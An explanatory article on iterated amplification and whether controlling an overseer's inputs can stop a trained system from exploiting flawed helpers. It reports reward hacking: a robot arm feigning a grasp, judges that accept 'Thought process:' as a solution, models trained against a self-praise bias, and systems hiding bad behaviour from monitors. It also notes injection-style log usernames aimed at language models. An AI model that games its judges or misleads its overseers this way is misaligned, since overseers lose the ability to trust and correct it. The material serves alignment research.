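# Limiting optimisation pressure on the overseer's inputs in amplification-based alignment

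## How does a system in training come to exploit the model that helps to train it?

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system do what its developers intend. This is hard partly because developers must express their intention in a form that a training process can use. A short program can decide who won a game of Go, but nobody can write one that decides whether a legal opinion is sound, and people are too slow and expensive to mark every answer a system produces during training. Developers therefore often train one model with the help of another. The model they intend to deploy is the *main system*. A *helper* is any model they use to train or check it, and an *overseer* is a helper, or a person with helpers, whose answers or judgements supply the training signal.

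If training rewards the main system for outputs on which the helper errs, the main system learns to produce more of them. Its measured performance then rises, but its real performance may not. An *exploit* is an input on which the helper errs in a way that training then rewards or copies. Developers can try to build a helper with fewer flaws, or limit how strongly training optimises against the one they have. Iterated amplification, a training scheme that researchers at OpenAI described in 2018, suggests controlling the inputs that reach the helper instead, so that training does not reward exploits at all.

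### Ways of training a main system

*Reward training*, technically called reinforcement learning, works by trial and error. The system produces an output and receives a numerical score, and the training algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring outputs more likely. A *reward model* can supply the score when no formula can. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, of a simulated robot or a computer game, and asked which clip was better. They then fitted a neural network to those choices. If R1 and R2 are the total scores the network gives the two clips, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is exp(R1) / (exp(R1) + exp(R2)), and fitting adjusts the network until these predictions match people's choices. The network then provided most of the scores used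 in training, and people gave feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions with its environment.

In *imitation*, developers collect demonstrations and train the main system to reproduce them, without using a score. This works well only up to roughly the level of the demonstrators.

*Amplification* is meant to get past that ceiling. In Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei's *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018), a person answers a hard question by splitting it into subquestions, passing these to copies of a model, and combining the replies. The person and the copies together should do better than either alone. Developers then train one model to give the group's answers directly, which is faster. This step is called *distillation*, and iterated amplification alternates between the two.

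In *debate*, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed in *AI safety via debate*, two AI systems state answers to a question and take turns making short statements, after which a judge picks a winner. The reward depends only on the verdict. The scheme relies on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei treat as an empirical question. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that debate helped human judges, but produced no comparable gain in most settings when weaker language models were the judges, and sometimes made them less accurate.

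### One training step

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) train a language model on mathematics problems, with a second model as judge. The main model produces eight answers to each problem. The judge compares each answer with a reference solution and accepts or rejects it, so the main model's output is the judge's input. The training algorithm gives each accepted answer a reward of one and each rejected answer zero, then subtracts the average reward of the eight and divides by their standard deviation. The result determines how far the algorithm raises or lowers the probability of that answer. If the judge accepts one answer of the eight, that answer gets a value of about 2.5 and each of the others about −0.35. If it accepts six, each accepted answer gets only about 0.5.

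The algorithm does not take into account why the judge accepted an answer. Some judges of this type accept a lone opening brace, or just the words "Thought process:", as the correct solution to a mathematics problem. The algorithm then makes that output more likely, just as it would a correct solution. This push is largest, and does the most damage, on hard problems, because the main system seldom solves them honestly and a wrongly accepted answer is often the only one in its group to earn any reward. Lyu and colleagues saw exploitation on their hard problems but not on their easy ones.

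A simple sum makes the general point. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the judge's score as

score = true quality + bias + noise

where the bias term gathers up everything the judge favours for bad reasons, such as length or flattery. Training pushes up the left-hand side. It has no access to the terms on the right separately, so it will raise whichever of them is easier to raise. To make this visible, the same researchers gave a judge a known flaw, a bonus for answers that praise themselves, and trained a small language model against it on medical questions. The model had scored 42.8 on a health benchmark before training. Training without the bonus took it to 47.4, and training with the bonus took it down to 36.1. Since the experimenters planted the flaw, the result is evidence about what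 training does with a flaw once one exists, and says little about how common such flaws are.

However, training cannot reward an error that the main system never produces. A judge may have many blind spots, but only those the main system happens to find matter in a given run. Lyu and colleagues multiplied how often the main system produces a pattern by how often the judge wrongly accepts it. The product predicted which flaw training would exploit first better than either rate did alone. *Optimisation pressure*, the strength with which a training or search process selects whatever scores highest, therefore acts on the outputs that the main system actually produces.

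### Reward hacking

The outcome is usually called *reward hacking*. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes it as gaming an objective with solutions that are literally valid but miss the designer's intent. The paper traces one source to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure which tracks a goal tends to stop tracking it once somebody optimises the measure hard. The term has since come to cover several mechanisms. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, lists the exploitation of a learned reward alongside others, such as passing visible software tests without solving the task or tampering with the environment in which the test runs. Input control is mainly relevant to the exploitation of a learned reward and to close variants in which the helper supplies answers instead of scores.

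Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) formally defined reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. A proxy, the score used in training, is *unhackable* if raising its expected total can never lower the expected total of the true reward. They prove that this condition is very strong. If the system can adopt any policy (a rule, possibly a random one, for choosing actions), two reward functions that are not equivalent can meet the condition only when one of them is constant, and therefore useless as a guide. An imperfect but informative helper is thus hackable in principle. The theorem establishes only that a bad policy exists, and a given training run may not arrive at it, so schemes that restrict where training can go could still help.

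The best-known small example is a simulated robot arm in OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017). The arm was supposed to grasp an object, and people judged its attempts from video clips. It learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The evaluators could not tell the difference in a flat image, so they approved of these clips. The reward model learned to score such clips highly, and training on that reward reinforced the behaviour. No part of the system had to plan to deceive anyone. Hovering in front of the object was presumably easier to discover than picking it up, and it earned the same approval.

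OpenAI dealt with the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene so that evaluators could judge depth. This gave the overseer better information but did not change the incentive. The arm would still have been rewarded for any other pose that misled the evaluators.

One reply is that people can keep correcting the reward model during training. It then only has to be right about the outputs the main system currently produces, and new comparisons can correct each error as the system starts to exploit it. In experiments by Christiano and colleagues, when comparisons were collected only at the start of training, a system playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and kept up the same rally indefinitely. Continuing feedback guarded against such behaviour. But this works only if people recognise the error when they see it, which the evaluators of the robot hand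 did not, and correct it before the system has exploited it much.

The problem has also persisted in larger models. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behaviour in machine learning, many of them first-hand. It argues from its case studies that models trained on internet-scale data have not resolved these failures and can make them worse. Because the collection is anecdotal, it does not show how often the failures occur.

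### Two senses of "training input"

"Controlling the training inputs" can mean controlling the questions on which developers train the main system, or controlling everything the helper receives. Suppose that developers are training a system to summarise news articles and that a reward model scores the summaries. The developers choose the articles, but the reward model also receives the summaries, which the main system writes. However carefully the developers choose the articles, they leave half of the helper's input to the system in training. In the sum that Wang and colleagues use, the bias term depends only on the response, so the bias comes from the half that the developers do not control. Debate is even more exposed to this problem, since the debaters write everything the judge reads except the question.

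The two senses coincide when the helper receives a training question and nothing that the main system has written in reply to it. This happens in the version of iterated amplification that trains by imitation. Christiano and colleagues draw a question from a chosen distribution, have the person and the copies of the model answer it, and train the model to predict that answer. The copies receive subquestions, but the distribution must be broad enough to cover these, so they are training questions too. In many important applications, however, Christiano and colleagues would expect to learn a reward function from the amplified group and then train the model to maximise it. The overseer would then be grading the model's answers again, so its inputs would no longer be determined by the choice of questions alone.

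Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), makes a related distinction between two problems, the quality of oversight and the choice of tasks to apply it to.

### Incentive and ability

The terms "main system" and "helper" come from *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (Gleave and colleagues, 2023), published in March 2023 by FAR AI, a research nonprofit. Gleave and colleagues argue that most alignment schemes depend on some helper and fail if the main system exploits it. They divide the risk into the main system's incentive to exploit the helper and its ability to do so, and they rate five kinds of scheme. The ratings are their subjective judgements and are not based on measurements.

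| Scheme | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive to exploit the helper | Risk of exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward training on a learned reward model | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight (models help people to judge), such as debate | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation learning | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Iterated amplification by imitation | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing tools, such as adversarial testing | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

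In reward training, the main system has an "incentive" to exploit the helper in the sense that training increases the helper's score, so exploiting the helper is part of the objective whether or not the system wants anything. Imitation training pushes the system to match a fixed set of demonstrations, and the closest equivalent to reward hacking is fitting that set too closely. An auditing tool supplies no training signal, but developers still create some pressure to exploit it if they use its results to abandon a run or change the settings and try again. A main system that has long-term aims of its own and knows that audits are likely may also have reason to mislead the tool. Shah and colleagues similarly warn that using a monitor as a training signal could lead a system to hide bad behaviour instead of stopping it.

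The main system's ability to exploit the helper depends on computing power and on how much information it has about the helper. With *black-box* access, in FAR AI's usage, it has only general information about the checks that developers might run. With *query* access, it can submit inputs and observe the outputs. *Full* access includes the helper's internal parameters and source code. Reward training inherently provides something close to query access. A run like the one Lyu and colleagues describe sends the judge 76,800 answers and adjusts the main system according to the replies. The adversary in such a run may simply be the training algorithm.

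In the row for amplification, ability is high because the helper consists of copies of the model being amplified, so whatever that model has learned about its own weak points also applies to the helper. An exploit in a single subquestion could also spoil the answers built on it, up to the answer to the main question. Yet Gleave and colleagues put the overall risk below that of ordinary reward training, so they must give considerable weight to the low rating for incentive. They rate incentive low because whoever asks the subquestions needs useful replies, and a subquestion that makes the helper fail leads to a worse answer to the main question.

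Exploitation would matter little if helpers were reliable on every input, but Gleave and colleagues doubt that this will happen soon. They know of no machine learning system for a non-trivial task that has withstood a well-resourced attack. Even Go programs that play better than any human have lost to opponents trained to beat them. Their subjective estimates are a 20% chance that researchers succeed in making helpers this reliable before AI transforms society, and a 35% chance that nobody ever does. They therefore favour alignment methods that tolerate a flawed helper. Amplification, their example, might do this by choosing the helper's inputs so that the main system gains nothing by making the helper err.

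## Which questions does iterated amplification train on, and what chooses them?

Developers who use iterated amplification choose the questions they train the model on. Whoever splits those questions chooses the subquestions given to the model's copies. The case for amplification as input control rests mainly on these subquestions.

### The training loop

Christiano and colleagues call the person H and the model X. They write Amplify^H(X) for the two working as a group, in which H can consult several copies of X. The questions come from a distribution D, a rule for drawing questions at random with set probabilities. Four processes then run in parallel:

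1. The program draws a question Q from D. H writes a subquestion Q1, and a copy of X replies with A1. H writes the next subquestion after seeing that reply, and this continues for a fixed number of rounds, k. H then gives a final answer A, and the program stores the whole transcript (Q, Q1, A1, …, Qk, Ak, A).
2. A second model, H′, learns from the transcripts to predict what H does, meaning which subquestions H writes and which final answer H gives.
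3. The program draws more questions from D. This time H′ takes H's place and answers them with the help of copies of X. The program keeps only the question and the final answer, (Q, A).
4. X learns from these pairs to produce A when it receives Q.

H′ is meant to save human labour. It only has to learn how to split questions and combine replies, which should take much less data than learning to solve the whole task. It needs constant updating because H reacts to X's replies, which change as X improves.

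At the start X replies at random, so the group can answer only what H can answer alone. X learns to copy those simple answers. H can then hand simple pieces to X and answer slightly harder questions, which X learns to answer in turn. At each point the group is modestly better than X alone, and X keeps training to match the group as it improves. The finished model answers in one go. It need not split the question internally, and may well have learned a quite different method.

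X trains only on questions drawn from D, paired with the group's final answers. The subquestions and X's replies to them appear in the transcripts, which are used only to train H′. But X can't help H unless it can answer the subquestions, so any subquestion that H is likely to write must also be one that the program is reasonably likely to draw from D, split and answer as a separate question.

In one task from the 2018 paper, for example, the question is where item x ends up after k applications of a permutation, a rule for rearranging 64 items. For k = 40, H asks where x is after 20 applications, and then where the item at that position is after another 20. X can help only if it has learned the case k = 20, which depends on k = 10, and so on down to 2. If the program drew k evenly from 2 to 63, it would draw 2 or 3 only about 3% of the time, although all the other cases depend on them. Christiano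 and colleagues therefore drew the number of binary digits in k first, so that each of the ranges 2–3, 4–7, 8–15, 16–31 and 32–63 came up a fifth of the time.

For a toy task, developers can work out all the subquestions in advance. For a realistic task, Christiano and colleagues expect developers to start with the questions they care about and then construct a broader D themselves, but do not explain how. The obvious approach would be to add the subquestions that H and H′ actually write. The splitter would then determine much of what X trains on as well as what X's copies receive, and a subquestion that the splitter avoided would tend to be missing from both.

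### The 2018 experiments

Besides the permutation task, the experiments covered following a chain of variable assignments, summing a function over all inputs that match a pattern, finding the distance between two points in a network, and finding the root of the tree that contains a given point. All five have known solutions, but the researchers pretended not to know them and gave the system only the rules for splitting a problem and combining the answers, according to OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018).

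X learned all five tasks, needing modestly more training steps than a model trained directly on correct answers and about twice the computation per question. Direct training took tens of millions of correct examples, while amplification took between 6,000 and 24,000 queries to H, depending on the task. Accuracy fell slightly at each level of splitting, because the group could answer a harder question only if X answered several easier ones correctly.

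H was a hand-written program rather than a person, and it split every question by a fixed procedure. It could also look up basic facts, such as where the permutation sends a single item, without going through X. The experiments support the claim that the loop can be stable without an outside measure of success, but they are not evidence that a splitter avoids subquestions the copies answer badly, because the program did not try to find and avoid X's weak points.

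To find the distance from x to y, the program queried X for the first point on the route and then checked that this point was linked to x. If it was not, the program returned a question mark instead of building on the reply. This check gives some useful protection against bad replies, but it inspects them after they arrive, and most real questions have no such simple check.

Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller (2019), in *Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, proposed, among other follow-up projects, one on high-school mathematics to test whether learning to split problems improves on ordinary supervised learning. Splitting questions has since become a common way to get better answers from a language model that has already been trained. The *Review of Inference-Time Scaling Strategies* (2025) describes least-to-most prompting, in which a language model breaks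 a query into subqueries and solves them in turn, including the earlier solutions in each new prompt. *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a separate "decomposer" model to write subquestions that guide another model's reasoning. In both cases a model splits the questions, whereas the original proposal had a person do it.

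### One question split into three

OpenAI gives the example of defending a collection of servers and routers. A person might split this into attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how those attacks might interact. Suppose the question comes with the network's configuration files and logs as background material, which the paper calls the context. In the 2018 design, X read the whole context, while H saw only small parts of it. The group's work on this question then involves the following inputs.

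| Who receives it | What it contains | Who wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| The person | The question of how to defend the network | The developers, who set up D |
| Copy 1 of the model | A request to consider attacks on the servers | The person |
| Copy 2 | A request to consider attacks on the routers | The person |
| Copy 3 | A request to consider how the attacks might interact, with a description of each | The person wrote the request, and copies 1 and 2 wrote the descriptions |
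| All three copies | Configuration files and logs | Staff, software and anyone else who can get text into a log |
| The person, before answering | Three replies | The three copies |

Training then pairs the original question with the person's final answer. None of the inputs in the table come from a process optimising for a high score. Reward training would add one more input, the main system's own answer, submitted for a rating.

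Still, the person wrote only part of what the copies read. Copy 3 works from text that other copies produced, so a mistake by copy 1 can mislead it. The logs are a more serious problem, because an intruder might try to log in under a username that reads as an instruction to a language model. The system would record the username, and careful wording of the subquestions would not remove it from the context. The 2018 experiments could not have revealed this kind of problem, because the program generated every context at random and nobody was trying to make X fail.

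### Why the splitter would avoid harmful inputs

The low rating for incentive in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* rests on the claim that whoever splits a question wants a correct answer, and so has a reason to avoid subquestions that the copies would answer badly. Suppose the person has noticed that the model invents details when asked for the most devastating attack on a router, but is reliable when asked to list the known weaknesses of a particular make. Someone who wants to protect the network will ask for the list. A search for the subquestion that gets the most impressive reply also optimises the choice of input, but unlike the person, it can benefit from the model's errors, so it might well settle on the devastating attack.

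Paul Christiano had made a version of this argument in 2016, about outside attackers. In the arrangement he considered, the overseer never looks at a large input whole. Some copies of the overseer read small pieces of it directly. Everything else a copy receives depends on both the outside input and the overseer's effort, while processing that input, to produce only material that it can handle correctly. An attacker controls the outside input, but a harmful text has to survive this processing before it reaches most of the copies. Christiano hoped that this would make attacks harder to construct. He later added that the arrangement could not work on its own, though he still thought the basic approach plausible.

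The overseer's effort might help even against a weakness that nobody has found. Christiano imagines a model that fails on one particular phrase. The overseer does not know the phrase, but it can treat its input with suspicion and vary its own wording at random, which makes it harder for an attacker to get the overseer to write any exact sequence of words. This helps only if the phrase is unusual. A model that failed on common phrases would be too unreliable to start from.

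Christiano's version of the argument concerns an outsider who wants the system to fail, while the claim about incentives concerns pressure that training creates. Amplification looks stronger against the second danger. When developers draw harmless questions from D, there is no attacker, and what the copies receive depends mainly on the overseer's effort. A copy may still receive an input it handles badly, but only by accident. How often this happens depends on whether the splitter can recognise a risky subquestion and has a safer one available.

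A good motive at the top level also does not automatically carry over to the agents working on subgoals. *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, gives the example of an operator who wants to increase YouTube's revenue. One group of helpful agents proposes increasing the number of views. Another group takes on that subgoal without understanding its purpose, and achieves it by counting every view three times. No one intended to mislead the operator, and "increase views" is an ordinary instruction. The person who combines the replies would have to notice that the figures were inflated.

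### Where the incentive comes from

None of this avoidance comes from the training objective. When X learns by imitation, training adjusts it to make the following quantity as small as possible:

imitation loss = average of −log p(A | Q), with Q drawn from D and A given by the group

Here p(A | Q) is the probability that X assigns to the group's answer. The loss is low when X predicts that answer well, whether or not the answer is true. H′ likewise learns to match H's choices, good or bad. If H often wrote subquestions that confused the copies, H′ would learn to write them too, and X would learn the confused answers. Both models could still have low losses. If the system avoids harmful inputs, it does so because H wanted a correct answer and the models copied how H tried to get one.

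Christiano and colleagues compare their loop with the one behind AlphaGo Zero, a Go program. In both, a slow process improves on a network's choices and the network learns to imitate the result. In Go, the slow process is a search for winning moves, and the rules of the game determine who has won. Amplification has no such external objective, and its goal is only implicit in how the person coordinates the copies. The network therefore has no outside score to exploit in training, but nobody can use such a score to detect when the person splits questions carelessly.

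In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) explains that if this training worked perfectly, it would produce HCH, an enormous tree of humans who answer questions by consulting one another. Since the tree contains only people, and developers can control what those people do, Hubinger hopes to ensure that all the optimisation comes from them rather than from, say, ideas that spread through the tree because they are good at spreading. He adds that the tree's safety depends heavily on which people are in it and what policy they follow. Training would need unlimited data, model capacity and time to reach this limit, so HCH describes what imitation aims at more than what any real run would produce.

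Reward training has a different objective, which training makes as large as possible:

expected reward = average of R(Q, A), with Q drawn from D and A given by the model

R is the overseer's rating. The important change from imitation to reward training is that X, not the group, supplies A. *Reinforcement Learning in the Iterated Amplification Framework* (William_S, 2019) describes the reward version of amplification as finding the answer that the amplified overseer approves of most when asked how good it is. The search therefore writes part of the overseer's question, and a wrong answer that the overseer overrates can win. An imitating model can also learn the overseer's mistakes, but only those the overseer makes on questions drawn from D, and its loss does not reward finding more.

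The argument therefore supports the imitative version of amplification, which is only part of what Christiano had in mind. According to *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, imitation is more a way to get each new model started than a way to make it safe. For safety, the agenda relies mostly on training the model on the amplified overseer's approval and on work on robustness. Those parts need a separate defence.

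Even in the imitative version, a person writes few of the subquestions. In the 2018 experiments, H answered at most 24,000 queries on any task, and H′ split the questions for all the question-answer pairs X learned from. If H were a human, their caution would reach X only through H′, which could learn it only from the situations in the transcripts. If X developed a new weakness, H′ would have no example to copy until H had run into the weakness and changed course. Christiano and colleagues also expect that a sufficiently capable X could eventually take over finding useful subquestions. Hubinger notes that the model can stand in for the human a fixed fraction of the time, or mainly when it is confident.

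A stand-in trained by imitation may still be about as careful as the person it copies, at least on familiar questions. The argument would change if developers trained the splitter by rewarding subquestions that led to highly rated final answers. If a subquestion made a copy produce a false but persuasive reply, and the judge of the final answer believed it, training would make the splitter more likely to ask that subquestion again.

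## What must hold for the choice of questions to keep harmful ones out?

Iterated amplification controls the helper's inputs only if whoever splits the questions keeps harmful ones away from the copies of the model. That claim combines six premises:

1. The overseer that the process starts from rarely fails on ordinary inputs.
2. The overseer wants correct answers.
3. It can avoid harmful questions, including kinds that it does not know about.
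4. No outside party controls the original question.
5. The distilled model copies the overseer's caution as well as its skill.
6. One bad answer does not corrupt the rest.

During training, developers can choose who writes the original questions. The other premises are predictions about people, learning or large groups of copies, and are harder to check.

### How good the starting overseer must be

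Christiano thinks amplification might make a fairly secure overseer more secure, but probably cannot fix one that often fails on random inputs. He considers people secure enough to start with, since other people cannot reliably exploit them. He judges security by how hard it is to find a bad input, not by how common bad inputs are. Hardly anyone would open a lock with a million possible codes by accident, but a thief who could try a thousand codes a second would need at most 17 minutes. Similarly, a search for high scores can find bad inputs that ordinary questions would rarely hit.

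*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post on debate from the UK's AI Security Institute, states a similar premise more exactly. It assumes that a person wrongly answers at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from some distribution μ, and that nobody knows which ones. If ε is 0.01, the person would get at most about 100 of 10,000 such questions wrong. In the post's version of debate, one debater argues that a statement is true, and the other tries to refute it and may alter some of the person's answers. If both have unlimited ability, the first debater can win only with an argument that would still hold despite that many errors. The 2018 version of amplification has no such safeguard, and its final answer may depend on every subanswer being right.

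Replying to the same post, the computer engineer Wei Dai asked how anyone could measure ε when many of the questions people would want answered have no known correct answers. Developers could measure it on questions with known answers, but they would then have to assume that the error rate carries over to the rest. The bound also holds only for questions drawn from μ. A person who errs on one in a thousand of those questions may err on most of the questions that a search selects.

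Some human errors are also systematic. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) warn in *Confirmation Bias* that evaluators' biases can lead to such errors when people check the work of models more capable than themselves. Splitting a question among more copies does not average out a bias that all the copies have learned from the same people.

### What the overseer wants

A person can want a correct answer and still set up a process that produces harmful inputs. In *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2018) objects that a system of well-meaning parts need not be well-meaning as a whole. He imagines people who each work for one day, pass messages to one another and never see the overall plan. Together they could carry out the steps of a program that none of them understands, and their good intentions would not affect what the program did.

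Christiano replies in the same document that his argument never assumed that good parts make a good whole. In his view, harmful behaviour comes from particular optimisation pressures. He wants to start with weak agents free of these pressures and combine them in ways that add none. But he agrees that well-meaning agents could still carry out a harmful search. For example, a splitter might ask a copy to try a thousand versions of an argument and return the one that other copies find most convincing. The splitter wants the truth, but it has started a search that favours arguments that mislead the copies.

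The argument therefore needs more than the premise about motive. The overseer must also recognise which ways of finding an answer create this pressure, and be able to do without them. Yudkowsky doubts that many limited agents working together can deeply understand a hard subject without running a program they do not understand. Christiano sees this as a disagreement about whether people can split up difficult intellectual work, and hopes that experiments on simple tasks will help resolve it.

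In the comments on *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, Christiano lists pressures that could remain even so. People in the system may optimise deliberately to stay competitive, and may be unable to do so safely. Patterns may spread among the copies because they are good at spreading. A person's own way of working may sometimes turn into pursuing a harmful aim. He writes that he is struggling with these problems but believes there are plausible ways to deal with them. Patterns that spread are hard to stop by controlling inputs because they can arise without an attacker. If an alarmed reply tends to make its reader write alarmed questions, alarm will spread through the group whether or not it is justified.

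Wanting a good outcome can also conflict with wanting a correct answer. An overseer who believed that a truthful reply would cause a disaster might well give a false one. Developers who choose people for their good character cannot assume that those people, or models trained to imitate them, will always answer the question they are asked.

### A danger the overseer cannot recognise

Christiano gives the example of a model that fails on the phrase "not playing solitaire", a weakness the overseer has no time to discover. In a harder version, the model fails if it merely thinks of the phrase. If it read a message one letter at a time, it might get as far as "not playing so", consider how the sentence could end, and fail without warning.

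No copy is allowed to read the whole message, so one copy receives only a reference to a list of characters. It can ask about the characters and groups them into words. Other copies each see a single word and answer questions about it. The group then builds up the meaning in the same way, so one copy might work with "the claim that x has property y" while others deal with x and y. The group might therefore understand the sentence without any copy reading the three words together.

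But the copies also write to one another, and one of them might produce the phrase by chance or because an attacker has steered it to do so. The overseer therefore varies its wording at random. Suppose it has 50 equally likely ways to word a subquestion, and one contains the phrase. If the overseer always used that wording, every copy that read it would fail. If it chooses at random, a copy fails 2% of the time. If three copies receive separately worded versions and the majority decides, the failure rate falls to about 0.12%.

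Random wording helps here because it makes the copies fail separately instead of all together, and a vote can deal with separate failures. An attacker also can't succeed just by inserting the phrase, but has to create a situation in which the overseer will probably write it even though it chooses its words at random.

This protection has several limits. If half of the natural wordings contained the phrase, a majority of three would fail half the time, as often as a single copy would. Some tasks leave little choice of wording, since anyone checking a line of code or a clause in a contract has to look at the exact text. Distillation could also remove the randomness. A model that has learned to word questions in 50 ways will vary them only if developers sample from its outputs. If they always take the most probable output, an attacker can predict the wording.

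Rewording a question does not help when the danger lies in its meaning. Every paraphrase of a persuasive but false argument still contains the argument, and somebody eventually has to judge it. Christiano accepts this and hopes that people could judge such arguments in small steps too, but he considers it an open question whether they can.

### Whether people have adversarial inputs too

An *adversarial input* is one that somebody has designed or selected to make a system fail. For example, tiny changes to a picture, often invisible to people, can make an image classifier label it wrongly. Dai argues that human values and judgement probably have a similar weakness. He once thought people had the equivalent of software bugs, which show up in rare cases, but he came to think it more likely that people judge sensibly only within a small, ill-defined region of possible inputs and often judge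 badly outside it.

If he is right, replacing a flawed reward model with a careful person protects less than it seems to. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* cites cults as evidence that people are open to extreme manipulation. Some members have lost their possessions, liberty and even lives, although humans evolved among others who tried to manipulate them and should be fairly good at noticing it.

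One reply to Dai is that people can reason explicitly and notice when a quick judgement is wrong. Explicit reasoning has worked well in environments very different from the ones humans evolved in, whereas image classifiers fail on pictures almost identical to their training data. Dai grants that intuition and explicit reasoning can check each other, and that this may often be enough against other people. He doubts that these checks would be enough against much stronger optimisation, because a persuasive false argument could mislead people even when they reason explicitly, and intuition and explicit reasoning can err in the same direction.

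For amplification, much depends on how unfamiliar the questions become. Human judgement is probably reliable when a person asks about known weaknesses in a router. After many rounds, the group may be weighing plans and arguments that no human has ever met. Some of these could mislead the overseer even if nothing had selected them to do so, and reliable judgement on everyday questions is only weak evidence that the overseer would judge them well.

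### Who writes the original question

An outsider who controls the original input can try many versions and keep one that gets past the overseer's precautions. That input could look innocent and still lead some copy, several steps later, to write a harmful subquestion.

Gleave and colleagues think developers could probably keep outsiders away from a system while it is still vulnerable, though not easily. They could train it on a network with no outside connection, or in an isolated environment open only to approved users. Isolation would not stop the main system from exploiting a helper, because training requires the two to exchange information. It would also have to end if the finished system is to answer the public's questions. Even during training, outside data could still contain harmful text, and researchers' choices about which runs to keep could still add optimisation pressure.

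### Copying the caution as well as the skill

When a model learns to split questions by imitating a person, almost every example shows the person's skill, but only a few may show their caution. If the person splits 24,000 questions, the most that any task in the 2018 experiments needed, and one in 10,000 calls for unusual care, the training data would contain only two or three such questions.

Training would also do little to correct the model if it ignored them. Suppose it copies the person perfectly elsewhere, but gives the cautious choice a probability of only 1% in the cases that need it. Its loss in each of those cases is −log(0.01), or about 4.6, but together these cases add less than 0.0005 to its average loss over all questions.

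Yudkowsky asks how quickly an imitation loses the good qualities of the original as it becomes less exact. He would largely trust a model that behaved just like Christiano but was slightly less intelligent. A model that only passed for human in conversation would not reassure him about faults that people cannot detect. He also argues that imitating someone exactly is harder than outperforming them, since a Go program indistinguishable from a particular master is harder to build than one that could beat that master. A model able to imitate people exactly might therefore already be powerful enough to be dangerous.

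Christiano agrees that perfect imitation is implausible and says that his approach does not rely on it. He hopes to train imperfect imitators that make many mistakes but do no harmful optimisation, so that they could be less competent without being less safe. For this he relies on a smarter overseer with some insight into how the model reaches its outputs, and on separate methods for finding situations where the model would behave worst. The premise that caution survives distillation therefore depends on these tools as well as on imitation.

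Developers could also keep training on the subquestions that arise, as Christiano proposes for questions that change over time. Training would then cover more of the situations that matter, and later training could correct mistakes that did no lasting damage. But good average performance on past questions doesn't guarantee good performance on the next one, so it gives little protection if a single failure could be catastrophic.

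### How one bad answer spreads

Suppose that the overseer splits a question into three subquestions, splits each of those into three more, and continues for five levels below the original question. The resulting tree contains

1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 = 364

questions, or nodes. If a copy fails on each node with probability 0.1%, independently of the others, the chance that at least one node fails is 1 − 0.999^364, or about 30%. A model that is right 99.9% of the time would still make a mistake somewhere in nearly a third of such trees.

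The obvious remedy is voting, where three copies answer each question and the majority decides. A node then fails only if at least two copies fail. If each copy fails with probability p, the chance that a node fails is 3p²(1 − p) + p³, which is about 0.0003% when p is 0.1%. The chance of a failed node anywhere in the tree drops to about 0.1%. Both figures assume that the copies fail independently.

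| How each node gets its answer | Chance that some node fails |
|---|---|
| One copy | 30% |
| Majority of three, all failures independent | 0.1% |
| Majority of three, a tenth of each copy's failures shared by all three | 3.7% |
| Majority of three, all failures shared | 30% |

Copies of one model are not independent in this sense. They have the same parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, so when given the same question they differ only in the random choices they make while answering. Voting can correct errors caused by those choices, but not failures caused by the question itself, because the same question will tend to mislead every copy. As the table shows, even a small proportion of shared failures undoes most of the benefit of voting. On a question where each copy fails 90% of the time, voting raises the failure rate to about 97%.

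The calculation also assumes that correct answers from different copies will match, but two sound plans for defending a network may have little in common. Christiano's version therefore has three copies talk, each propose an answer, and vote on which proposals are acceptable. This can reduce errors if sound copies recognise good proposals more often than chance. But a faulty copy that argues well could sway them, particularly if it is more capable than the other two.

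Using different models should make their failures less alike. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, a talk published by FAR AI, describes a way to combine several models with safety guarantees that hold as long as most of the models are good, even if an adversary controls the rest. The combined system may decline to answer, and the talk leaves open where the good models would come from. Different models can also share weaknesses. Gleave and colleagues report that an attack trained against one Go program, KataGo, won about 3% of its games against two others with no further training, far less than it won against KataGo but more than human professionals win.

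A failed node does not always spoil the final answer, because whoever combines the replies may notice that one is wrong. Let q be the chance that a wrong reply slips through and spoils the answer one level up. The expected number of failures that reach the top is then

p × (1 + 3q + (3q)² + (3q)³ + (3q)⁴ + (3q)⁵).

With p at 0.1% and one copy per node, this comes to about 0.36 if nobody catches a wrong reply, 0.02 if people catch half of them, and 0.002 if they catch four in five. Once they catch more than two-thirds, making the tree deeper adds little risk.

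Exploits are likely to get through more often than ordinary mistakes. A person may spot an arithmetic error, but an answer that succeeds by misleading its reader is hard for that reader to reject. Because the person reads each reply before writing the next subquestion, a bad reply to the first of the three main subquestions could also influence the next two and everything beneath them, 242 nodes in all. Gleave and colleagues warn that an answer that spreads through the tree in this way could make training unstable.

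### A model that can exploit itself

A model's knowledge of its own weak points can help it avoid asking its copies questions they answer badly. Gleave and colleagues point out that the same knowledge also helps it write questions that make them fail.

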